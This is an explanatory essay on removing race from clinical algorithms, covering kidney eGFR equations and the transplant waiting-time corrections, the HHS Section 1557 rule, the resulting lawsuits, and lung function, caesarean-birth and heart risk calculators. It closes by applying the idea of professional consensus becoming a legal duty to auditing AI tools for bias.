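$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \min\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012\ [\text{if female}]$$

Here κ is the same as before, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The researchers refitted the other numbers instead of just deleting the race term, so everyone's result changed.

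Removing race made the equation less accurate. Cusick and colleagues report that when researchers checked the 2021 equation against measured GFR, its estimates were too low for Black patients and too high for everyone else. The muscle explanation had lost its credibility, but the average difference in the data remained. The case for removal therefore needed other reasons. One was that the higher estimates from the race adjustment delayed Black patients' care. Another was that the category was very crude, because calculators offered only "Black" and "Not Black", with no option for patients of mixed ancestry.

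### One patient under both equations

Take a man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.4 mg/dL. Dividing by κ gives 3.4 / 0.9 = 3.78, so the min term is 1. Under the 2009 equation:

$$141 \times 3.78^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{50} = 141 \times 0.2005 \times 0.7038 = 19.9$$

That is his result if his record lists him as non-Black, and he qualifies for waiting time. If it lists him as Black, the result is 19.9 × 1.159 = 23.1, and he does not. Under the 2021 equation his race is irrelevant:

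$$142 \times 3.78^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{50} = 142 \times 0.2029 \times 0.7327 = 21.1$$

A Black man with these results therefore doesn't qualify whether or not the equation includes race, while a non-Black man with the same results qualifies only if it does. The outcome is different at a slightly higher creatinine level.

| Creatinine, man of 50 | 2009, non-Black | 2009, Black | 2021, anyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
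| 3.4 mg/dL | 19.9 | 23.1 | 21.1 |
| 3.6 mg/dL | 18.6 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| 3.9 mg/dL | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.9 |

At a creatinine of 3.6, the Black patient crosses the threshold only under the new equation. A 50-year-old man used to reach an estimated kidney function of 20 at a creatinine of about 3.39 if he was non-Black and 3.83 if he was Black. Now all men of that age reach it at about 3.56. The reform closed the gap by moving both groups, so non-Black men of that age with a creatinine between 3.39 and 3.56 have to wait longer than before to reach the threshold.

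How long the adjustment delayed a patient depended on how fast the disease progressed. Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient's result reached 20 only when the figure without the race term had dropped to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3. If that figure fell by a hypothetical two units a year, he would start accruing waiting time about 16 months after a non-Black patient with identical blood tests.

Deleting only the race term from the 2009 equation would have left non-Black patients' estimates unchanged. It would have given the Black man in the example an estimate of 19.9, instead of the 21.1 he gets from the 2021 equation. But the 2021 equation already underestimates Black patients' kidney function on average, and deleting the term would have made that error larger for patients like him. An estimate that is too low helps on a transplant list, but it can lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug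 or prescribe too small a dose.

### How the profession changed its mind

The race term dates from 1999, when researchers published the MDRD Study equation (named after a trial of diet in kidney disease). WHYY, a Philadelphia public broadcaster, reports that the adjustment rested partly on studies with small numbers of Black patients. Many laboratories printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, and left the doctor to pick. No law required anyone to use the race-based equations, but national guidelines recommended them, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients*.

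Published criticism of the race adjustment began years before most hospitals dropped it. Toni Martin questioned it in the *American Journal of Kidney Diseases* in November 2011. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, usually named as the first hospital to drop it, did so in 2017.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee followed in July 2020, and court records show how it made the decision. Students and residents began questioning the data behind the term in early 2019, reviewed the evidence, and concluded that no race-based difference in kidney function justified it. On 6 July 2020 a senior executive told colleagues that laboratory reports would stop including the adjusted figure on 8 July. Decisions like this applied only at the hospital that made them.

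In the same summer, Vyas and colleagues published a critique of race adjustment across many specialties in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Becker's *The Future of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* quotes their central warning that clinicians who put race into their tools risk treating racial disparities as "immutable facts" instead of injustices. The critique reached people outside nephrology, though it had no legal force. In September members of Congress asked a federal research agency to review the use of race in clinical algorithms, and in February 2021 the agency asked clinicians and researchers for evidence.

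In September 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all American laboratories adopt the 2021 equation immediately. It favored the equation because it did not use race, its developers had drawn on a diverse population, and any laboratory could adopt it at once using only the usual creatinine test. The task force also judged the equation accurate enough and thought its errors would not fall disproportionately on any one group. It wanted wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, because combining the two markers gives a better estimate.

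This too was advice, because medical societies cannot give laboratories orders. But it was a turning point, since a hospital that kept the old equation after September 2021 could no longer cite the specialty's leadership for support. A STAT article reposted by the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026) describes the long process of reaching agreement, which divided nephrology for years. Some other specialties have moved more slowly. The Markup's *Is the Patient Black?* (2025) counted 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity in March 2025.

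### The transplant network's two rules

The first binding requirement came from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a private non-profit, ran the network under a federal contract and owned the software that ranks patients. Hospitals must follow the network's policies to list patients for a transplant.

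OPTN records that its board banned race-based eGFR calculations on 27 June 2022, and that the ban took effect a month later. The ban applied to the figures that transplant hospitals entered for the waiting list, so a hospital could in principle have kept using the old equation for everything else, such as dosing drugs.

The ban did not restore waiting time to patients who had already lost years of it, and the network had no procedure for doing so. The board unanimously approved one on 5 December 2022, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, and the procedure took effect on 5 January 2023.

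The correction demanded much more of kidney programmes than the ban did. Every programme had to identify Black candidates whose qualifying date depended on a race-adjusted result, check whether a race-neutral calculation would have qualified them sooner, and apply to the network for the extra time, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Programmes also had to notify patients when the review began and when it ended, and confirm by 3 January 2024 that they had completed all these steps. They must still assess newly registered candidates, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

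Each application relied on an old blood test that gave a result above 20 with the race adjustment and 20 or less without it. WHYY describes transplant staff working evenings and weekends to find records that were years old. Some candidates had no such test, and others had reached kidney failure without one, so a patient's gain depended partly on whether someone had kept the records.

The choice of race-neutral formula could also matter. If the man in the worked example was Black and had a creatinine of 3.4 in an old record, deleting the race term from the 2009 equation gives a result of 19.9, which is low enough to backdate his waiting time, while the 2021 equation gives 21.1, which is too high.

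UNOS reported that by 5 July 2023 the median award was 1.7 years of waiting time, and 506 candidates with corrected times had received a kidney. The most complete count comes from a study by Khazanchi and colleagues, which HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* summarises. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates gained waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. The total was 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 years each, which is well above the median because some candidates gained far more than others.

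### From a proposal to a legal duty

HHS proposed the Section 1557 rule in August 2022, a week after the network's ban took effect. The proposal discussed the race-adjusted equation as an example of a clinical algorithm that may discriminate. It was not binding, but hospitals could see from it that the department that enforces civil rights in health care regarded the formula as a problem.

The 2024 rule is law, but the text of section 92.210 does not mention the kidney function equation, which appears only in the preamble, where OCR explained the rule. The section is still unusually easy to apply to the old equation, because race is an explicit input. The duty to identify tools in paragraph (b) therefore covers the equation, and so does the duty to mitigate in paragraph (c).

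OCR discussed this example in its letter of 10 January 2025. It wrote that "given the public information" about the equation, covered entities must make efforts to reduce the risk of racial discrimination from its use. The letter is guidance, so it gives the agency's reading of the rule and creates no new obligation. But OCR treats published evidence as notice of the risk, so a hospital that still used the old equation could not plausibly claim it was unaware of the problem.

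OCR lets hospitals keep the race-adjusted equation, but they must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients marked "Black" do not miss out on referrals, transplant listings or other services for which they would have qualified if marked "non-Black". To reduce that risk, OCR suggested either switching to an updated equation without race or putting measures in place to ensure that staff follow proper protocols when they use the old one.

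The second option leaves the race adjustment with very little effect. If a Black patient must receive every service he would qualify for under the lower number, a hospital can no longer use the higher number to deny him any of them, and it has little apparent reason to keep calculating it.

The two options can also give different answers. If the hospital keeps the 2009 equation and treats the man in the example as non-Black, a creatinine of 3.4 gives a result of 19.9 and he qualifies for waiting time. If the hospital follows OCR's other suggestion and adopts the 2021 equation, his result is 21.1 and he does not qualify. OCR probably did not notice this, and it would be odd to penalise a hospital for adopting the equation the specialty recommends. But even for a single well-understood formula, removing the input and equalising the outcome are different goals.

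Most of the work of correcting this tool was done before the two duties of effort took effect on 1 May 2025. The task force had made its recommendation more than three and a half years earlier, and the transplant network had finished the main round of its correction.

### Whether care changed

Cusick and colleagues tested whether the new equation affected care at Stanford Health Care, which adopted it on 1 December 2021. They used the records of 574,194 adults who had at least one creatinine test between January 2019 and September 2023. About 5% were recorded as Black or African American. The researchers compared the two equations' results, then compared quarterly rates of referrals and visits to nephrologists with their estimates of those rates under the old equation.

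The scores changed as intended. Black patients' eGFR fell by 10% on average, and 18% of their measurements moved to a more severe stage of disease. For everyone else, eGFR rose by 5% on average and 12% moved to a less severe stage. (The man in the worked example shifts by similar amounts, down 8% if Black and up 6% if not.)

Care hardly changed after the switch. The quarterly referral rate for Black patients was 34 per 10,000, compared with an estimated 38 without the switch, and their visit rate was 189 per 10,000, compared with an estimated 188. The researchers found no meaningful change for other patients either.

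The study covers only one health system, and only 5 per cent of its patients, about 29,000 people, were Black, so the gap between 34 and 38 amounts to roughly a dozen referrals a quarter. Most of the reclassified patients also moved between the two mildest stages, where a specialist referral is less likely anyway, so the study provides little evidence about patients with an eGFR near 20. But it does weaken the simple argument that Black patients saw specialists too late because of the adjusted equation and would see them sooner without the adjustment. Even if OCR's letter is right that the adjusted equation has led to fewer referrals, removing the race term does not automatically undo the effect. Doctors also consider diabetes, blood pressure and other conditions when they refer patients, and some patients lack insurance or live far from a clinic.

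The results for transplants are more encouraging. Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 kidney candidates, 31.1% of them Black, in a quasi-experimental design, meaning one without random assignment. *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the waiting-time correction was associated with a short-term rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. A one-off correction should produce roughly this pattern, because the patients who gain the most waiting time move up the list and get their kidneys first.

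The two studies are compatible because they examine different interventions. At Stanford, doctors received a somewhat different number and could choose whether to act on it. The transplant network changed patients' places in a ranking that depends heavily on waiting time, and it made hospitals look for the people the old equation had harmed. The network's approach had a measurable effect and took far more work. It redistributed kidneys without adding any, so some other candidates presumably waited longer.

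### The lawsuits

Patients who learned about the adjustment from the correction notices began to sue. Reuters had counted at least ten suits against UNOS by October 2024 (Robinson, 2024, *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*). The suits mostly rely on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act and on state law, not on section 92.210. Private claimants under Title VI have to prove intentional discrimination, which is easier here than with most biased tools because the formula treated patients differently by race on its face.

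Anthony Randall sued UNOS and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles in April 2023. He had been tested monthly for years but began to accrue waiting time only in January 2018. In December 2022, Cedars-Sinai called him in for a transplant, kept him waiting for 17 hours and then gave the kidney to another patient. Randall alleges that with a corrected waiting time he would have received that kidney or an earlier one. He wants to represent other Black patients, including about 27,500 on the national list.

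In March 2024 the judge let most of the case proceed (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, 2024). The Title VI claim against UNOS survived, as did claims against both defendants under California's civil rights statute and a claim that Cedars-Sinai had breached its duty of loyalty to Randall. The judge dismissed his request for an injunction because he had received a kidney after suing. She rejected the argument that he had sued too late, since a patient on a waiting list expects to wait and has no reason to suspect that his race is delaying him. In February 2026 she was still considering whether to certify a class action (Daily Journal, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026).

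Dexter Welch's suit against UNOS and Vanderbilt has produced the most detailed ruling, dated 19 February 2025 in Midpage's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2025). Welch started dialysis in April 2018, and Vanderbilt put him on the transplant list the next year, with his waiting time counted from the start of dialysis. In late 2023 the hospital found a test from September 2011 with a race-adjusted result of 23 and an unadjusted result of 19. The network gave him another 2,417 days of waiting time, or about 6.6 years. By then he was too ill for a transplant, and the hospital had made him inactive on the list in October 2022.

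Vanderbilt argued that race-adjusted equations had been the national standard of care. That would be a strong defence in a malpractice case, for the reasons given in the previous section. The judge thought it did not answer a discrimination claim, and left it to a jury to decide whether the hospital had discriminated intentionally. He also refused to treat the suit as a malpractice case. Treating it as one would have ended it on procedural grounds.

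UNOS won on Title VI because the statute covers only recipients of federal financial assistance, and the judge held that UNOS was a contractor selling a service. The claim against UNOS under Tennessee's human rights statute survived. Caulder (2026), in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*, reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia let a Title VI claim against UNOS go ahead. The Georgia decision does not necessarily contradict the Tennessee ruling, since Welch's claim also passed this early stage and failed only after the judge examined the contract.

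Causation is usually the hardest thing for a patient harmed by a score to prove, but Welch had unusually good evidence. The network's software records each ranking of candidates for a kidney. Welch's expert reviewed 307 of these rankings and concluded that, with the correct waiting time, Welch would probably have received an offer by July 2019. Vanderbilt disputes this, and a jury could still reject it. Few other decision tools have both a fixed threshold and such a complete record of who received what.

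The defendants also point to each other. KREM quotes Swedish, a Seattle hospital facing a similar suit, as saying it "always complied" with UNOS policies. Vanderbilt likewise argued that it had followed an accepted standard in accordance with UNOS policy. UNOS contends that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. If both accounts are right, nobody in the system was responsible for checking whether the formula was sound.

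The Vanderbilt ruling might lead a hospital's lawyers to conclude that it is safer not to check its tools for discrimination. Vanderbilt dropped the race term two years before the network required it, and the judge treated its announcement as evidence that it had known the term was discriminatory. He had other grounds, including a draft message to patients that left out race when explaining why their numbers had changed, and the delay in correcting Welch's waiting time. He counted that delay from July 2020, although the network offered no way to correct waiting times until January 2023. Vanderbilt clearly controlled only the following eleven months, when the procedure was available and the 2011 test result was in its own files.

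## Lung, childbirth and heart scores, where agreement was weaker

In the kidney reform, the specialty's leaders eventually backed one replacement that any laboratory could use, and the transplant network could give hospitals orders. Professional bodies have also taken race out of lung function tests, a calculator used in childbirth and the main American equations for heart risk. In those cases, doctors disagreed more about the change or its consequences, or found that it had little effect on their practice.

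### Lung function tests

A patient having spirometry blows into a tube as hard and for as long as she can. The machine records the total volume she breathes out, called forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume she breathes out in the first second, called FEV1. These volumes vary with age, sex and height in healthy people, so software compares hers with the values a reference equation predicts for similar healthy people. Doctors read each result as a percentage of the predicted value, or check whether it falls below the fifth percentile for that group.

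For decades, predictions of a patient's normal lung function took race into account. *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis* puts the adjustment in American spirometers at 10% to 15% for patients labelled Black and 4% to 6% for those labelled Asian. The adjustment lowers the prediction, which makes the same breath look healthier.

*Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 40-year-old man, six feet tall, with an FEV1 of 3.50 litres. The equation for white patients predicts 4.50 litres, so his result is 78% of the predicted value and just below the fifth percentile of 3.56 litres. The equation for Black patients predicts 3.84 litres, so the same result is 91% of the predicted value and well above the fifth percentile of 2.95 litres. A doctor would investigate the first result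 and probably not the second.

Something similar happened to a worker whom Aaron Baugh, a lung specialist in San Francisco, describes in Harvard Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated*. The worker had severe symptoms, but the machine listed him as Black and rated his lungs normal. When he mentioned that one of his parents was white, staff changed his recorded race with one click, and his result changed to a significant disability.

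The adjustment has helped some Black workers and harmed others. In 1978, federal regulators proposed a 15% adjustment in a rule on cotton dust because they feared that employers would otherwise turn away Black applicants with low readings. But in the 1990s, the manufacturer Owens Corning used race-specific criteria to argue that Black asbestos workers in Baltimore were not impaired enough to join a class action (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025, *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*). A judge rejected the argument in 1999. Any change to the equation will hurt somebody, because a low reading hurts a job applicant but helps a claimant.

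#### A recommendation with reservations

The American Thoracic Society, the main US society for lung specialists, held a workshop on the question in 2021 that reached no consensus. Five studies published afterwards favoured a single equation, and 30 of the 33 participants eventually recommended using one. The society published its position in April 2023.

The three dissenters had different objections. One thought that patients should be compared with people of their own self-identified race, and believed that ancestral climates had left heritable differences in body proportions. Another worried about losing precision. The third accepted dropping race-specific equations but disliked the replacement, GLI Global, because its makers had used race to build it. GLI Global is race-neutral only in that nobody has to enter the patient's race. It is a weighted average across the racial groups in the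 older data, and Bhakta and colleagues concede that it is "not truly race agnostic".

The recommendation was cautious despite the 30 to 3 vote. The society warned that nobody had counted the patients whose results would cross a threshold and that the harms were uncertain, whereas the kidney task force had told every laboratory to switch immediately. In August 2023 the society joined three other respiratory societies in a review of the evidence and the research still needed (Marciniuk, Becker and colleagues, 2023).

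#### Who gains and who loses

Many decisions depend on whether a result is above or below a fixed percentage. Each of these hypothetical patients, taken from Bhakta and colleagues, has a result close to such a threshold.

| Patient | Threshold | Black equation | Average equation | White equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man of 60 with scarred lungs | Refer for transplant below 40% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
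| Man of 60 awaiting lung cancer surgery | Exercise test first if below 30% | 31% | 28% | 26% |
| Woman of 54 buying life insurance | Higher premium below 60% | 60% | 56% | 52% |

If all three are Black, using the average equation means that the first is referred for a transplant earlier, the second has another test before his operation, and the third loses money.

National projections suggest these effects could be large. Harvard Public Health reports an estimate that up to 12.5 million Americans could receive a different diagnosis and that about 750,000 Black adults might no longer qualify as firefighters. Under the same projections, about 1.27 million white adults would newly meet the firefighting standard. Disability pay could change for 413,000 veterans, rising by a total of $1.1 billion a year for Black veterans and falling by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. About 150,000 white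 veterans would lose money, most of them $4,110 a year and the rest $1,991.

These figures overstate the practical effect, because the researchers applied both equations to a sample of the whole population. Most of those people will never take the test, and few want to be firefighters. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, which covers 8,431 Black and white individuals, is a better guide to what a clinic would see. The share of Black individuals with a restrictive impairment (lungs that appear to hold too little air) rose from 26.8% to 37.5% with the race-neutral equations, while the share of white individuals fell from 22.6% to 18.0%. On those figures, a laboratory that switches would find a restrictive impairment in about one more of every nine Black patients it tests.

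Doctors at laboratories that have switched report less disruption. At the University of Colorado, which adopted a similar equation in 2022, a review of about 250 patients found little change in eligibility for transplants. Doctors can weigh a borderline score against scans and symptoms, but many disability offices work from a chart based on the lung test alone.

#### From recommendation to practice

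The New York City health department's Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms recruits hospitals and other institutions that agree to stop using race-adjusted tools. According to the Digital Medicine Society's *Removing harmful race-based clinical algorithms*, every member that chose to drop the kidney equation did so, some before joining. Of the eight that chose to change lung testing, five were still planning the change in 2024.

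Disagreement probably doesn't explain this, since these institutions had volunteered to remove race. The Digital Medicine Society blames the cost of new hardware and software, which left members waiting for grants. One manufacturer supplies the new equation as a free software patch, but a laboratory running an outdated version of Windows needs a full upgrade first, and some spirometers are too old to update. At Boston Medical Center, replacing the equipment and explaining the new results to other departments took a year.

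Later evidence suggests that many laboratories had switched by then, though it comes mostly from university hospitals. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, surveyed lung specialists between February and May 2024. Of those who answered the question, 54% said their laboratory used a race-neutral equation, 30% said it did not and 16% were unsure. An earlier survey of 47 division directors, which they cite, found that 66% of institutions used one only six months after the recommendation. In the 2024 survey, only 66 of the 231 specialists contacted replied, and 95% of those worked in academic settings, which tend to adopt new recommendations sooner. The national figure in early 2024 was probably lower than either survey suggests.

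Opinion seems to have changed faster than equipment. In a 2021 survey of trainees and programme directors, reported in *Perspectives on Using Race in Pulmonary Function Testing* (2024), most favoured race-specific equations. Only 9% of the specialists surveyed by Brems and colleagues wanted to use those equations alone. The two surveys covered different groups, so the real shift may be smaller.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former service members, had switched about 30% of its laboratories to race-neutral results when it paused in January 2024. A study had suggested that surgeons shown these results would be less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients, and the organisation had worked for years to close the racial gap in lung cancer treatment. David Au, one of its lung specialists, told Harvard Public Health that the main concern behind the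 pause was creating disparities "that the organization had already resolved".

Some of its own clinicians objected to the delay. In *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now*, Sporn, Conner and colleagues (2024) describe how their veterans' hospital in Chicago dropped the race-specific equations in August 2022, before the national recommendation. Six of the eight facilities in their regional network had followed. The clinicians accepted that some Black patients might be refused surgery and some white veterans might lose benefits, but argued that the remedy was to find better ways of judging surgical risk and disability.

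Other rules may also make it harder for a hospital to switch. In July 2025, Khazanchi and colleagues found that regulations of two federal workplace safety bodies and the Department of Veterans Affairs still required race-based equations in certain programmes. Most states rely on the American Medical Association's impairment guides for injured workers' compensation, and the current edition still recommended those equations. The guides' editors had accepted a change in July 2024 but had not yet published it. A laboratory might therefore have to use the new equation to diagnose a miner and the old one to support his compensation claim.

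### The calculator for birth after a caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another one or try for a vaginal birth. A vaginal birth avoids the risks of repeat surgery, but if the attempt fails, she may need an emergency operation. In 2007 the federally funded Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units research network published a calculator that estimates her chance of success from her age, body mass index, birth history, and race and ethnicity. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorsed it, according to *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms*.

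Recording a woman as Black or Hispanic roughly halved her predicted odds of a successful vaginal birth. If the calculator gives a white woman a 75% chance of success, or odds of 3 to 1, it gives a Black woman with the same history odds of about 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance. An obstetrician who recommends a vaginal birth only above 65% would then recommend it to the white woman but not to the Black woman, solely because of the race term.

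Some clinicians used the calculator this way. *Automating Racism* describes interviews with 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites in 2019 and 2020, and recordings of 14 appointments. Clinicians who used strict cut-offs steered low-scoring Black and Hispanic patients towards repeat caesareans. Some did not explain the calculator, so patients had to work out for themselves that race had lowered their score. A study this small can show how the harm happens, but not how common it is.

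The calculator's accuracy is also hard to interpret, because staff influence the outcome it predicts. A labour counts as a failure if the obstetrician ends it with a caesarean, and obstetricians differ in how long they wait. If they waited less time with Black women, a formula fitted to those records would predict a lower chance of success for Black women, and a difference in how obstetricians acted would look like a difference between patients.

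In 2021 the research network published a version that dropped race and ethnicity and added a history of chronic hypertension (high blood pressure). Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, attribute the difference in risk to the higher rate of hypertension among Black and Hispanic women, and call the new version more accurate. The improvement is clear for a Black woman with normal blood pressure, whose score is no longer lowered because of a condition she does not have.

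The Digital Medicine Society warns that body mass index and chronic hypertension, the new input, can bring bias back into a calculator that leaves out race. Doctors can at least measure and treat hypertension, but it is more common in the groups whose scores the old terms lowered, so part of the gap between groups may remain.

This reform needed no new machines, because clinicians usually use the calculator on a website. But New York coalition members that chose this calculator found that their clinicians rarely used it, and that even so, race often influenced how they counselled women about labour after a caesarean. A coalition subcommittee responded by promoting shared decision-making, in which the woman's values and circumstances guide the choice.

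Deleting a variable could not have fixed this. Section 92.210 is also limited here because its duties of effort apply to tools, and an obstetrician's unspoken assumption about Black women is hard to call one. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still covers the advice she gives. In 2022 NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system with about 25,000 births a year, started a programme to find out what its clinicians were doing. Its survey, described in *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment*, asked whether they knew about the revised calculator and which factors they considered in counselling.

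### Heart risk

Doctors decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol, based partly on a patient's estimated chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. From 2013, American doctors used the Pooled Cohort Equations, which have separate versions for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. Patients of other races usually got a white version.

The gap between the Black and white versions varies. The table applies the equations to nonsmokers without diabetes who have total cholesterol of 213 mg/dL, HDL ("good") cholesterol of 50 and an untreated systolic blood pressure of 120.

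| Ten-year risk | White version | Black version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman of 55 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Woman of 65 | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Man of 55 | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Man of 65 | 11.9% | 9.0% |

For both women and the younger man, race raises a Black patient's estimated risk and so makes treatment more likely, the reverse of its usual effect in the kidney and lung equations. For the older man, it lowers the estimate by about a quarter. A biological reason seems unlikely for a difference that changes direction between ages 55 and 65. The change probably arose because the researchers fitted each version separately, with far fewer Black participants.

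In November 2023 the American Heart Association published replacement equations, called PREVENT, that do not use race. Khan and colleagues developed and validated them with records of more than 6 million adults, as described in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*. The new equations add kidney function, estimated with the race-free equation, and an optional index of neighbourhood deprivation. They also predict heart failure, which the older equations did not.

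The new estimates are much lower. Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates Using the PREVENT Equations*, applied the old and new equations to a national sample aged 40 to 75. Average estimated ten-year risk fell from 8.0% to 4.3%, and among Black adults from 10.9% to 5.1%. If doctors kept the existing treatment thresholds, the number of adults who qualified for a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke would drop from 45.4 million to 28.3 million. About 4.1 million of those losing eligibility were already taking a statin.

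*Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations* (2024) uses a wider age range and a somewhat different method. It projects that 14.3 million fewer people would receive or qualify for statins and 2.6 million fewer for blood pressure drugs. This could lead to 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years. The change would affect a larger proportion of Black adults than of white adults.

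Removing race explains only part of this. Estimates fell for white adults too, mainly because the older equations relied on older data and overestimated risk for many people today. The projected harm is about one heart attack or stroke for every 150 people who lose eligibility, and the others would avoid years of pills they did not need. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the treatment threshold, which guideline writers can change. The 2025 American blood pressure guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered its risk threshold for starting drugs from 10% to 7.5%, although the new figure also counts heart failure.

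Few people objected to removing race from the heart equations, and the argument moved to who should get treatment. A hospital that adopted PREVENT without changing any treatment thresholds would have removed the race variable but also withdrawn preventive care from a disproportionate number of Black patients.

### Whether race should ever be an input

The most direct argument for using race is accuracy. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* cites evidence that Black people have 12% to 15% lower lung function than white people of the same age, sex and height. It finds that statistical models fit worse without race, and suggests that a race-neutral equation could label healthy people as ill. In the survey by Brems and colleagues, lung specialists mentioned misclassifying disease more often than any other drawback.

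The reply is that a better fit may only reflect the effects of bad conditions. Premature birth, polluted air and childhood infections all stunt lung growth, and Black children in the United States face more of them. A reference group of "healthy" Black adults therefore includes people whose lungs never grew to full size. An equation fitted to that group will predict a typical Black patient's result quite accurately and classify it as normal, which is unhelpful if the test is meant to detect damage.

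A fairer test is whether race helps to predict something other than the score. Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023) report in *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* that including race gave no advantage in modelling breathlessness or damage visible on scans. Other studies found that Black and white people with the same score had more similar death rates when researchers used a single equation for everyone. Bhakta and colleagues admit that this match may be a coincidence, because lung disease accounts for little of the difference in death rates between the two groups. The evidence supports only the claim that dropping race makes the lung equations no worse at predicting illness. Nobody yet knows how many of the patients newly classed as impaired are really ill.

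The second argument is that removing race can deprive patients of treatment, and lung cancer surgery is the most worrying case. Surgeons use spirometry to judge whether a patient can live with less lung. If race-neutral equations make Black patients' lung function look worse, some may miss an operation that would have cured them. But if the old equation overstated their lung function, some had operations that were too dangerous for them. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that race-adjusted equations are no better at predicting complications after surgery. A low score should also lead to further tests before anyone refuses to operate. The risk of lost treatment therefore seems a better reason to switch equations and track who gets surgery than to wait.

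The argument is stronger for scores that predict an event, such as a heart attack. If Black patients have more heart attacks than their other risk factors suggest, a score without race will underestimate their risk and some will miss out on a useful drug. Flawed records can have a similar effect. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, 2024) found that recorded family history predicted colorectal cancer less well in Black patients, plausibly because their records were less complete. A model that allowed for race predicted better and put more Black patients in the high-risk group.

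Opponents answer that race is a poor substitute for whatever causes the extra risk. Using it treats a rich Black patient and a poor one alike, and depends on a label that patients may reject or change. They would rather measure the cause. The childbirth calculator does this with hypertension, and PREVENT's use of neighbourhood deprivation is an attempt to do the same. Measuring the cause is better where the data exist, but where they don't, leaving race out can make predictions worse for the people the reform is supposed to help.

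Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues take a middle position they call "race-aware", in which developers should not use race as a stand-in for biology but may use it deliberately to counter the effects of racism. For lung tests, Hughes (2024) proposes in *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports* that laboratories note a patient's ethnic origin in the report without changing the numbers. A doctor could then take it into account, though the New York experience with childbirth counselling suggests that leaving race to a doctor's discretion also has risks.

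The case for a race term is therefore weakest when the term sets what counts as normal, as in the lung equations, because it can hide the harm the test is meant to find. The case is strongest when the score predicts an event that doctors can verify independently, the term improves that prediction for the group concerned, and the group gets more care as a result. The old heart equations did lead to more care for many patients, but their estimates for older Black men show why a developer would have to prove that the term improves prediction for the group concerned.

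## How professional consensus becomes a legal duty

The medical societies that rejected the old kidney equation in 2021 had no power to stop anyone using it. By January 2025, OCR was telling hospitals that they must make efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from it. The argument that leads from the societies' advice to OCR's demand has five premises:

1. Specialists agree that a practice is harmful.
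2. A workable alternative exists.
3. The agreement is public, so users have notice of the harm.
4. A reasonable user with notice changes the practice.
5. A court or regulator may treat failure to change as a breach of duty.

With AI, the harmful practice is relying on a tool without checking whether its errors harm some groups of patients more than others, and the alternative is to check. Each premise can be disputed, and some objections are stronger against a duty to audit than they were against the kidney reform.

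### Objections and replies

Specialists can agree on something that is wrong or self-serving. Stewart and Peck, both prominent lawyers for injured patients, complain in *A Bridge Too Far* (2025) that many medical guidelines contradict one another and that some come from bodies with conflicts of interest. They cite *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014), in which a federal appeals court found that two laboratory societies had written guidelines to limit their own members' liability. The court gave those guidelines no weight, which suggests that judges can tell good agreement from bad. Rosoff, a legal scholar, thinks courts may need to distinguish guidelines that rest on research from those that rest mainly on a committee's agreement. The premise therefore requires agreement that holds up under scrutiny of who reached it and how.

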